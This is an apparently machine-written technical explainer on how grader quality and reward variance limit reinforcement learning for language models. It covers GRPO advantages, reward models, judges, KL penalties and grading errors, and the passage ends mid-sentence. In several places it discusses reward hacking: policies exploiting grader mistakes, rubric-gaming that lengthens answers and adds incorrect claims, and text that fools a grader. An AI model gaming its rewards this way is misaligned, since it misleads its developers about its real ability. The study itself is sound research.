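# How the quality of the grader limits what reinforcement learning can teach

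## Policies, graders and how a grade becomes an update

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a model makes an attempt, something scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Programs have learned to play chess, Go and video games this way, using scores supplied by the rules of the game. Language models have no such rules, so their developers have to build something that scores the attempts.

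The two main forms of reinforcement learning for language models differ in how they score answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, uses a model of what people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name that dates from 2024 according to the RLHF Book, an open textbook on the subject, uses a program that checks a final answer or runs tests. Both depend heavily on the grader, because training pushes the model towards whatever scores well, whether or not it deserves to.

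Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. The model answers by sampling from this distribution, and training shifts probability from some outputs to others. The *grader* is whatever scores the outputs.

Suppose, as a running example, that a model writes mathematical proofs. It makes eight attempts at each problem, and a grader marks each attempt pass (1) or fail (0). Real systems come close to this. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes training a proof-writing model against a second language model that scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a run in which the policy wrote eight programs per prompt in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and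 the verifier's output determined the reward.

### From eight grades to one update

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses some form of policy gradient. In its simplest form, the change to the model's weights $\theta$ after one attempt $y$ at a prompt $x$ is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to that attempt. The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes the attempt more likely, and $A$ sets how far to move in that direction. If $A$ is negative, the weights move the opposite way and the attempt becomes less likely.

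The raw grade could serve as $A$, but then failed proofs would contribute nothing, and a passing proof would get the same weight whether the problem was trivial or barely solvable. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the score the policy usually gets on that prompt, and call the difference the *advantage*. As long as the baseline doesn't depend on the particular attempt, subtracting it makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update.

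Older methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) train an extra network to predict the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, dispenses with that network and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. One round goes as follows:

1. Sample a group of $G$ attempts from the current policy. The example has $G = 8$; *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
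2. Score each attempt, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation, so that $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$.
5. Update the weights by the average of $A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ over the group, times a learning rate.

Suppose two of the eight proofs pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing proof gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failing proof gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The two upward pushes and the six downward ones add up to zero. Other pass counts give different weights:

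| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A lone success on a hard problem therefore has a large effect on the update, and so does a lone failure on an easy one. If all eight attempts get the same grade, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

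The division by the standard deviation is open to dispute. It gives extra weight to problems that the policy almost always or almost never solves, and a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out, so that the two-pass group gets +0.75 and −0.25. The RLHF Book points to a cost: the variant gives less weight to problems where only a few attempts succeed, and those may be the ones with the most to teach. (Software also differs in a small way. Some libraries compute the sample standard deviation by default, which is 0.463 for this group, and the advantages then come out at +1.62 and −0.54.)

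The full GRPO objective also contains a clipping rule from PPO, which limits how far several updates on the same batch can move the policy. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so the clipping had no effect.

The grader contributes only eight numbers to this update. The policy gradient doesn't depend on how the grader produced them, and the policy receives no explanation of what was wrong with a failed proof. In the basic version, each number also applies to the entire attempt, so every word of a passing proof gets +1.73, including any pointless detour. *DeepSeekMath* also tested scoring each reasoning step separately, which worked better than one score at the end but requires a grader that can judge unfinished work.

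### Where the grader's knowledge comes from

A grade can only carry information that someone or something put into the grader. The four kinds of grader in common use differ most in where that information comes from.

A **learned reward model** is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. Its knowledge comes from examples, typically pairs of answers where a person has said which is better. The standard training method, the Bradley–Terry model, treats the difference between two scores as a prediction about that choice:

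$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}.$$

If one answer scores a point higher than another, the model predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The training labels can also come from an answer key instead of human preferences. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, labelled its reward model's training data by checking final answers against a rule.

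A **language-model judge** is a general model given instructions for grading, often a written rubric. It relies on those instructions, on what it learned in training, and sometimes on further training as a judge. For example, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems that call for proofs, generated candidate proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of them. They then used reinforcement learning to train the judge to predict the mathematicians' scores, with a reward of one minus the size of its error.

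This left a loophole, since a judge could give a flawed proof the right low score while citing flaws that weren't there. Shao and colleagues trained another model to check whether the cited flaws were real, and added its verdict to the judge's reward. By that checking model's own ratings, the average quality of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The checking model was itself graded against the judgments of human experts.

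A **test suite** runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Whoever writes the tests has to know the right result for each input. An answer key for numerical maths problems works the same way, with one expected result per problem. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes rewards from deterministic checkers, including unit tests, as reliable and hard for the policy to manipulate directly. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) is much more critical, arguing that tests cover only a limited set of cases, that models increasingly write the tests themselves, and that coverage gets worse as problems get harder. Part of the disagreement is about what "reliable" means, because a deterministic test suite always gives the same program the same grade, even when that grade is wrong.

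An **exact checker** grades by a sound general rule. A proof checker for formal mathematics, for example, confirms that each line of a proof follows by the rules of logic. It needs no sample solution, so it can grade proofs for problems nobody has solved before. Reward models and language-model judges can also grade without a sample solution, but their grades depend on what they learned in training and can be wrong. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) give the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system. The problem must first be written in formal language, and the checker's guarantee covers only that formal statement. If the formalisation is wrong, the checker can accept a valid proof that doesn't answer the original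 question.

### The reward in training and the reward that matters

The *proxy reward* is the score the grader gives an output, and the *true reward* is the score the output deserves. Computing the true reward for every attempt is usually impractical, so developers train the policy to maximise the proxy instead and hope the true reward rises with it.

The gap can be wide even when the grader makes no mistakes by its own standard. A checker that compares final answers can mark every answer correctly and still pass a solution with bad reasoning or two errors that cancel out. Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often judge flawed proofs to be valid. Formal verifiers don't close the gap on their own either. In the Dafny run, training quickly raised the average validation reward from the untrained policy's 0.022, but *Automating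 Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* cautions that the rising curve measures success at satisfying the verification pipeline, which may differ from progress on the original tasks.

A pass-or-fail grader can make two types of error: a *false positive*, where it accepts a wrong output, and a *false negative*, where it rejects a right one. In the earlier group with two passes, suppose that one of the passing proofs has a hidden gap and one of the six failures is valid but oddly written. The flawed proof gets +1.73, the same as the sound one. The valid but odd proof gets −0.58 and becomes less likely, along with the five bad ones, and the training log looks the same as it would if every grade were right.

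*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a weak or biased grader may reward spurious solutions, so the policy learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, while an overly strict grader can stifle exploration.

How often a grader errs depends on what it is grading. A measurement is *on-policy* if it uses outputs that the current policy produces. Published benchmarks for reward models mostly use answers from other sources. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy measured this way can mislead, because during training the grader scores only the policy's own outputs. Those outputs also change as the policy learns. A judge that marked 95% of proofs correctly in the first week could, unchanged, do much worse in the fourth if the policy has moved on to kinds of proof that the judge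 handles badly.

(Training itself is rarely on-policy in the strict sense. Large systems generate attempts on some machines while they update the weights on others, so the attempts often come from a slightly older version of the policy.)

### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

One common safeguard is to charge the policy for straying from the model it started as. The training objective becomes

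$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the policy's outputs are on average under the policy than under that copy. It is zero if the policy has not changed. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily divergence is penalized.

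The penalty is much larger for a policy that starts doing something very unfamiliar than for one that does familiar things more often. Take $\beta = 0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath* (which put the penalty in a separate term of the loss, so the numbers here are only illustrative). Suppose training raises the pass rate on a problem from one in four to one in two, and the policy otherwise writes as before. The divergence is about 0.14 and the penalty about 0.006, which is tiny next to the gain of 0.25 in average reward. Suppose instead that the policy puts half its probability on a kind of text that the starting model produced once in a million attempts. The divergence is then about 6.2 and the penalty about 0.25. The penalty is the same whether that text is a trick that fools the grader or a new method of proof.

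The penalty helps the model keep abilities from earlier training. It also limits overoptimisation, which is training past the point where a higher proxy reward still brings a higher true reward. The penalty is less common than it used to be. According to the RLHF Book, many recipes for training reasoning models on verifiable rewards switch it off. The grader is then the main thing that steers the policy.

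### Two claims about the limits of a grader

The claim that a learner in this loop cannot surpass its grader can mean two things. In the proof example, it could mean that the policy can't learn to write better proofs than the grader could write, or that it can't learn to write better proofs than the grader could recognise. Silver and Sutton argue a version of the claim for human raters who judge an action without seeing its consequences. Relying on such judgements "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling", they write, because the agent can't discover better strategies that the rater underrates. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that reward models built from human preferences may be limited by the level of human performance, and that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback. A grader who can't follow a brilliant proof might fail it, and GRPO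 would then make such proofs rarer.

The other claim is that the grader must improve faster than the policy. *DeepSeekMath* gives an early, mild form of it, observing that as training goes on the old reward model "may not be sufficient to supervise the current policy model", and tries retraining it on the policy's newer outputs. Yuan and colleagues similarly object that frozen reward models can't improve while the policy does. Shao and colleagues set out to keep their system better at judging proofs than at writing them even "as the generator becomes stronger", and they call the difference the generation–verification gap. All three call for a grader that keeps up with the policy, but the strong form of the claim requires one that improves at a higher rate than the policy for as long as training continues.

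## When the training signal stops: rewards that do not vary

A policy can stop learning even when its grader makes no mistakes, because a group of attempts that all get the same grade adds nothing to the GRPO update.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived how the update depends on the split between passes and failures. If $k$ of $G$ attempts pass, then before any clipping or KL penalty the GRPO update for that problem is exactly

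$$\sigma\,(\bar s_{\text{pass}} - \bar s_{\text{fail}}), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Here $\bar s_{\text{pass}}$ is the average direction in weight space that makes the passing attempts more likely, and $\bar s_{\text{fail}}$ is the same for the failing ones. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's grades. It is 0.5 when four of eight attempts pass, 0.33 when one or seven do, and zero when none or all do. When only one attempt passes, it gets a large advantage, but its group still moves the policy less than an evenly split group does, other things being equal.

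### How often a group is unanimous

If each attempt passes independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ grades agree is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

For a problem that the policy solves one time in twenty, with eight attempts, this is 0.95⁸ plus a negligible term, or about 66%. Larger groups help a lot at moderate difficulty and much less at the extremes:

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
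|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.01% | close to 0 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 10% | 1% | close to 0 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

A small change in setup can determine whether training gets started. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a model with about a billion parameters that answered only 0.08% of grade-school maths questions correctly under one prompt. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight contain no success. With the same weights, a prompt with three worked examples raised the rate to 18.3%, and about 80% of groups then carried a signal.

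The losses can be substantial. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems that records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. They calculated that 44% of problems would give a unanimous group at $G = 8$ and 17% at $G = 64$. They also describe 11.2% as unanimous at any group size, because the model solved those problems in all 64 attempts or in none. The 11.2% figure is probably too high, because a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts will show no success in 64 attempts about 94% of the time.

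*Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the missing signal comes from sampling too few answers per problem. It reports that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% of a set of problems on the first attempt but 81.3% within 256 attempts. After some reinforcement learning, the share of problems with only correct answers was 35.3% with four attempts each and 10.2% with 256. So the policy could often have produced both correct and incorrect answers to a problem if it had been sampled more. But 256 attempts per problem takes far more compute than most training runs have, and the signal is still missing at ordinary group sizes.

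A group whose attempts all receive the same reward can still affect the policy if the training objective includes a KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 problems where a model's 512 attempts at each had all succeeded or all failed. The advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the update, so training on these problems mainly kept the policy close to its starting point.

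### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Unanimous grades are the extreme case of something more general. Razin and colleagues study *reward variance*, which is how much the grader's scores differ among the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. For a prompt $x$, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big],$$

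or half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly sampled attempts. With a pass-or-fail grader this is just $p(1-p)$: 0.25 for a problem the policy solves half the time, and about 0.01 for one it solves 99% of the time.

Reward variance is separate from accuracy, which Razin and colleagues define as the share of pairs of outputs that the grader ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores. A grader that gives a sound proof 0.801 and a flawed one 0.800 ranks them correctly, but the difference barely affects the gradient.

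Their first theorem concerns the time training needs to raise the average reward by some fixed amount. If $V$ is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts, that time is at least of order

$$V^{-1/3}.$$

The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. The minimum time is ten times longer if the variance is a thousand times smaller and the other terms in the bound (the KL coefficient, the length of outputs and some properties of the network) stay the same. Training can take much longer than this minimum. The bound holds because low variance makes the gradient small, and the higher derivatives of the objective shrink with it. The gradient therefore can't grow quickly during training, and the policy stays on a nearly flat stretch of the objective for a long time.

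The second theorem compares two graders. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate grader under which the true reward takes arbitrarily long to rise, and a wildly inaccurate one under which it rises fairly quickly. In the proof example, the accurate grader ranks every pair of proofs correctly but gives almost the same score to all the proofs that the policy is likely to write. The inaccurate grader gives one good proof a far higher score than anything else and ranks the other proofs wrongly. Training then concentrates on that one good proof, in a time at most proportional to one over its starting probability. (If there are $N$ possible outputs, this grader can be right on as few as $2/N$ of all pairs, namely the pairs that include the good proof.)

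The accurate grader is still useful. If the policy writes several proofs and the grader only has to pick the best one, a perfectly accurate grader is always optimal, because only the ranking matters. Training by policy gradient also depends on the size of the gaps between the scores.

The third theorem shows that the best grader depends on the policy. Suppose one grader rewards only a certain proof by induction, and another rewards only a certain proof by contradiction, and both proofs are good. A policy that sometimes writes the induction proof and almost never the contradiction proof will learn quickly from the first grader and arbitrarily slowly from the second. A policy with the opposite tendencies will learn faster from the second grader. Razin and colleagues set up the comparison so that both kinds of policy start with the same true reward, so neither is simply more capable. A benchmark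 that ranks graders without reference to a policy can't show which grader is best for a given policy.

All three theorems assume exact gradients, but real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. The second and third also assume a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible output, so learning to write one proof has no effect on similar proofs. In a language model, it usually does. The theorems show that extreme cases exist, but not how often ordinary graders come close to them.

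### An experiment with seven graders

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. They used a public reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward so that they could measure it throughout. They trained five reward models on preferences that followed ArmoRM's scores. These models differed in how many of their training prompts had pairs of answers from the starting policy; the rest had pairs from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset. The other two graders were ArmoRM itself and a version that kept ArmoRM's ranking but squeezed the scores together. The researchers put all seven graders' scores on a common scale.

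| Grader | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 100% on-policy prompts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Reward model, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward model, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Reward model, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
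| ArmoRM (the true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy against each grader for six epochs, three times over. The training method, RLOO, compares attempts at the same prompt as GRPO does but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. After one epoch, the properties of the graders had these correlations with the policy's improvement:

| Property of the grader | Correlation with rise in training reward | Correlation with rise in true reward |
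|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's outputs | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy averaged | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The negative numbers come from a handful of graders, including one that the researchers built to be perfectly accurate but to give rewards that barely vary, so they don't mean that accuracy does harm. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can change with the choice of graders. The more useful result, in the last row, is that variance and accuracy together predicted the rise in true reward better than either did alone.

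Training with the perfectly accurate grader, whose scores were squeezed into a narrow range, was much slower than training with less accurate graders. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

That advantage doesn't last. With longer training against a learned reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall. A second experiment, with publicly available reward models and several different policies, shows the same trade-off. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest variance for every policy, produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the rise didn't carry over into a higher true reward. High variance makes the policy change quickly, but whether the change is an improvement depends on the reward model's accuracy. A grader that flipped a coin would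 produce scores that vary a great deal but carry no information about quality.

### Why a group's scores stop differing

A log that shows zero variance doesn't show the cause, and the right response depends on the cause. The policy may be failing every time. The grader may be accepting every attempt, either because the policy has mastered the problem or because the grader is too lenient. Or the attempts may differ in quality in ways the grader can't detect, so they all get roughly the same score, whether high or low.

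*QUEST* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, ran into two of these problems in succession. At first, a judge scored each report against a list of criteria, and about half the scores came out close to the maximum. The judge then compared each report with one by a stronger teacher model and returned a win, a tie or a loss. The policy was still weaker than the teacher, so it lost nearly every comparison and the scores collapsed towards zero. Neither grader gave a usable signal, because the first was too easy for the policy and the second was too hard.

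The average score is enough to identify a group in which every attempt fails. When every attempt passes, it takes evidence from outside the grader to tell whether the policy has mastered the problem or the grader is too lenient or insensitive. The most direct test is to have experts or a stronger grader review a sample of the accepted attempts. If they find no faults and no consistent differences, the policy has probably mastered the problem. If they reject some, the original grader is too lenient. If they accept all of them but reliably prefer some to others, the original grader is missing differences that the policy could still learn from.

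A high score against a list of criteria is weak evidence of mastery. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined sets of criteria that gave most of their reward for things an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting. Listing every way an answer can mislead is much harder, so a policy can satisfy nearly all the criteria while its answers improve little by other measures. In that work, training raised the scores on such criteria while answers got longer and included more incorrect claims, although the evidence is correlational.

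When a group's rewards are nearly tied, another check is whether the attempts themselves differ. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built this check into training in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*. Their method measures how much wording the answers share and, using a separate model that turns each answer into a vector, how similar their meanings are. If the answers are alike by both measures, the method treats the policy's lack of variety as the cause and leaves the group out of the update. Otherwise it treats the grading criteria as the cause and saves the group as material for improving them.

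This is a sensible way to sort cases at first, but it can't show whether the model has mastered the task. Eight correct proofs in different words would count as a failure of the criteria, and eight copies of the same wrong proof would count as a lack of variety.

Outside benchmarks also help, though they can be hard to interpret. In a preliminary run with a different training schedule, Chen and colleagues found that 27% to 32% of groups had identical rewards up to step 800, and 44% did at step 1,000. From step 500 to step 1,000, the average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0. If the additional groups had identical rewards because the model had mastered their prompts, that mastery hardly improved its benchmark scores.

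### When noise takes the place of signal

Exact ties at least leave the policy alone. Near-ties can be worse, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose eight proofs are equally good, and a judge that scores from 0 to 1 gives six of them 0.85, one 0.86 and one 0.84. The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the proof with 0.86 gets an advantage of +2.0 and the proof with 0.84 gets −2.0. In the earlier group, where two of eight proofs passed, a passing proof got only +1.73. A random difference of 0.01 therefore pushes the policy harder than a correct proof did. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantages would be +0.01 and −0.01, and the update would be negligible.

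*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) gives the general argument. Treat each score as the answer's real quality plus noise. The variance of the scores in a group is then roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \tau^2,$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise. Dividing by the standard deviation scales this total to one in every group, however little of it comes from quality. If quality has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the noise 0.03, noise makes up about 8% of the total. If the answers become more alike and the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.01, the share is 90%, although the judge is no noisier than before.

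In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on open-ended tasks such as travel planning. As the policy improved, the judge's scores within a group of attempts bunched together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. When the judge scored the same attempt repeatedly, its scores varied about as much as the scores of different attempts did.

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models the judge's errors as independent and normally distributed. With eight attempts, an answer one standard deviation better than the group average then gets a positive advantage about 86% of the time if the noise is as large as the real differences. If the noise is three times as large, this falls to about 64%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

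If small differences in reward are random, the updates they cause cancel out on average over many groups, but they still make the policy wander and waste training. If the differences follow an irrelevant feature, such as answer length, the updates add up and the policy drifts in that direction. In both cases, the logged advantages look healthy while the policy learns little about quality.

An obvious remedy is to stop dividing, as Dr. GRPO does. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, leaving out the division while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against a learned reward model raised its win rate from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a creative-writing test. The change had little effect on maths problems with exact pass-or-fail grades. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning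 models, likewise found that removing the division made training more stable when most rewards were nearly the same, but made little difference when they were well spread.

The drawback is that groups with small but real differences then have very little influence, which brings back the slow learning that Razin and colleagues describe. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't solve this. It increases the measured variance, but it also magnifies the noise in a gradient estimated from a few samples, and it didn't change the trends in their preliminary experiments.

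### Finer scores

More detailed scores seem like a natural fix for a grader that produces many ties. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested this with two small policies that each wrote eight answers to every medical or scientific question. A language-model judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was a weighted share of the criteria the answer met.

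They measured the share of pairs of answers with identical rewards, and the share of groups in which all eight rewards were the same. The two shares can differ widely. If six answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, but the group still produces an update. With a true-or-false verdict on each criterion, 26% to 38% of pairs were tied, but only 3% to 8% of groups had eight identical rewards.

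Replacing the true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 reduced ties in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and reduced uniform groups in seven. A stronger model that had played no part in training then scored the finished policies. Policies trained with ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons with the larger judge but only three of eight with the smaller one, or 10 of 16 overall.

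The larger judge's ratings were, if anything, less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts, measured by agreement with three stronger models, though the comparison is slightly uneven because a rating can get partial credit for being close. The result fits the view that a grader needs to separate answers as well as rank them. But many of the gains were small, such as 0.261 to 0.269 on a medical benchmark, and the smaller judge's results suggest that finer scores help mainly when the judge can use the extra levels sensibly.

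The tie rate alone is also a poor predictor of how well the final policy performs. When the larger judge gave verdicts without written explanations, the share of uniform groups for one policy on medical questions rose from 6% to 39%, yet the trained policy did about as well as it did with explanations. When the smaller judge assessed all the criteria in a single call instead of one at a time, the share for the same policy on science questions rose from 3% to 34%, and its score on held-out questions fell from 0.516 to 0.494. Grading everything at once also made that judge more lenient, so the ties may not have caused the decline. It is hard to conclude more because the tie rates cover only the first 80 steps of one run in each setting.

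Finer scores can be particularly useful when every attempt fails. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) divides long tasks into subtasks that a program can check, so a failed attempt can still earn partial credit. If failed attempts are equally likely to complete none, one, two or three subtasks, the chance that eight failures all get the same score is about 0.006%, compared with 100% under pass-or-fail grading. The differences in score give the policy something to learn from, provided that completing more subtasks brings it closer to completing the task.

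Partial scores can also cause problems when GRPO rescales them. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) considers recommendation lists whose reward is the share of people who named a suggested item. If one list in a group of eight matches an item and the other seven match nothing, the successful list gets an advantage of +2.65, whether one person out of 40 named the item or all 40 did. In one run with a 3-billion-parameter model, the policy's KL divergence from its starting point jumped from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A version with a length control trained normally on another model, so this is more a worst case than a typical outcome.

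Another approach, used by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, is to rank attempts in a tournament instead of having the judge score each one separately. Comparing every pair among eight attempts takes 28 comparisons, and they run each comparison in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second answer. A shorter version compares each attempt with a reference attempt, then uses the results to arrange a knockout tournament. It comes close to the full ranking with about 14 comparisons. Their agents did substantially better than with ordinary GRPO. But a tournament produces a winner even if all the attempts are equally good, so it can still turn chance differences into advantages.

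### Resampling and harder problems

Training can also skip the problems that give no signal. *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses dynamic sampling, which discards every group in which all attempts pass or all fail and draws new problems until the batch is full. Its developers had found that the model answered more problems correctly on every attempt as training went on, which left fewer useful problems in each batch. Adding dynamic sampling as the last of several changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, from 42% to 50%. The developers added the changes in only one order, so some of that gain may depend on the earlier changes.

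Bay and Yearick ran a simulation that represented each problem by a single adjustable number instead of using a real language model. Resampling led to the fastest learning but needed 3.5 times as many attempts. *DAPO* argues that the extra attempts need not slow training down, because most of the waiting is for a few very long answers.

Dynamic sampling did less well in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), where using it with groups of eight improved the quantity that training optimises but not accuracy on the task. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove the correct answers to a problem and keep the bad ones. But the rule in *DAPO* drops whole groups, so the two papers may have tested different filters.

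Xiong and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the policy may never learn to solve a hard problem if the system discards it whenever all attempts fail. Their alternative makes more attempts at hard problems, for instance by sampling until a set number succeed. They report that, with the same total number of attempts, this method reaches a given level of performance up to twice as fast as using a fixed group size.

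The number of attempts required still grows quickly as problems get harder. Keeping the chance of a unanimous group below 10% takes about 230 attempts if the policy succeeds once in a hundred tries, and about 2,300 if it succeeds once in a thousand. If the policy never samples a correct solution, no number of attempts is enough.

Some methods update the policy even when all the rewards are equal. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes one that bases the advantages on how uncertain the policy was about each word. The weights still change, but the differences in advantage between words come from the policy's own probabilities, and the grader provides no information about which attempt was better.

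The remaining option is to change the problems. Xiong and colleagues mention a common practice of keeping only problems on which two to five of eight trial attempts succeed. At those pass rates, at most about 10% of groups would have identical rewards for every attempt. The selection goes out of date as the policy improves, so developers have to keep replacing mastered problems with harder ones.

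Harder problems restore the signal only if the grader can tell when the policy gets them wrong. A judge that passes any confident-looking proof will also pass confident-looking proofs of harder theorems. Rad and colleagues observed that test suites' coverage gets worse as problems get harder, which suggests a similar risk. The policy's real success rate may fall to one in two, which would be ideal for learning, while the grader still accepts all eight attempts.

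## Random and systematic grading errors

A grader whose scores vary will keep the policy changing, but some of those scores will be wrong. Developers can compensate for errors that only slow learning by training longer, but longer training makes things worse if the errors change what the policy ends up learning. Experiments have found both effects, depending on the kind of error.

### How random errors affect the update

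Rad and colleagues analysed graders that make random errors, meaning that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the attempt is right or wrong. Suppose the grader accepts a share $a_R$ of right attempts and a share $a_W$ of wrong ones. The difference is *Youden's index*, which comes from the evaluation of medical tests:

$$J = a_R - a_W.$$

It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong attempts equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong attempts more often than right ones.

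If a share $c$ of the policy's attempts at a problem are right, the mean reward and its standard deviation are

$$q = c\,a_R + (1-c)\,a_W, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. In a large group, the average advantages are therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{right}] = \frac{a_R - q}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-c)J}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{a_W - q}{\sigma} = -\frac{cJ}{\sigma},$$

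and the gap between them is $J/\sigma$. Since $\sigma$ is positive, the sign of $J$ settles the direction of learning. Right attempts become more likely if $J$ is above 0 and less likely if it is below 0. At exactly 0 the policy drifts without direction.

Suppose 10% of the proof-writing model's attempts are right, and the grader accepts 90% of right proofs and 20% of wrong ones, so $J$ is 0.7. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 9 right proofs and 18 wrong ones. Training still favors right proofs, even though two thirds of the rewarded proofs are wrong. The mean reward is 0.27 and the standard deviation is 0.444, so a right proof gets an average advantage of +1.42 and a wrong one gets −0.16. Wrong proofs get most of the rewards only because there are so many of them. The grader rejects most wrong proofs, and the negative advantages from those rejections outweigh the positive advantages from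 the wrong proofs it accepts.

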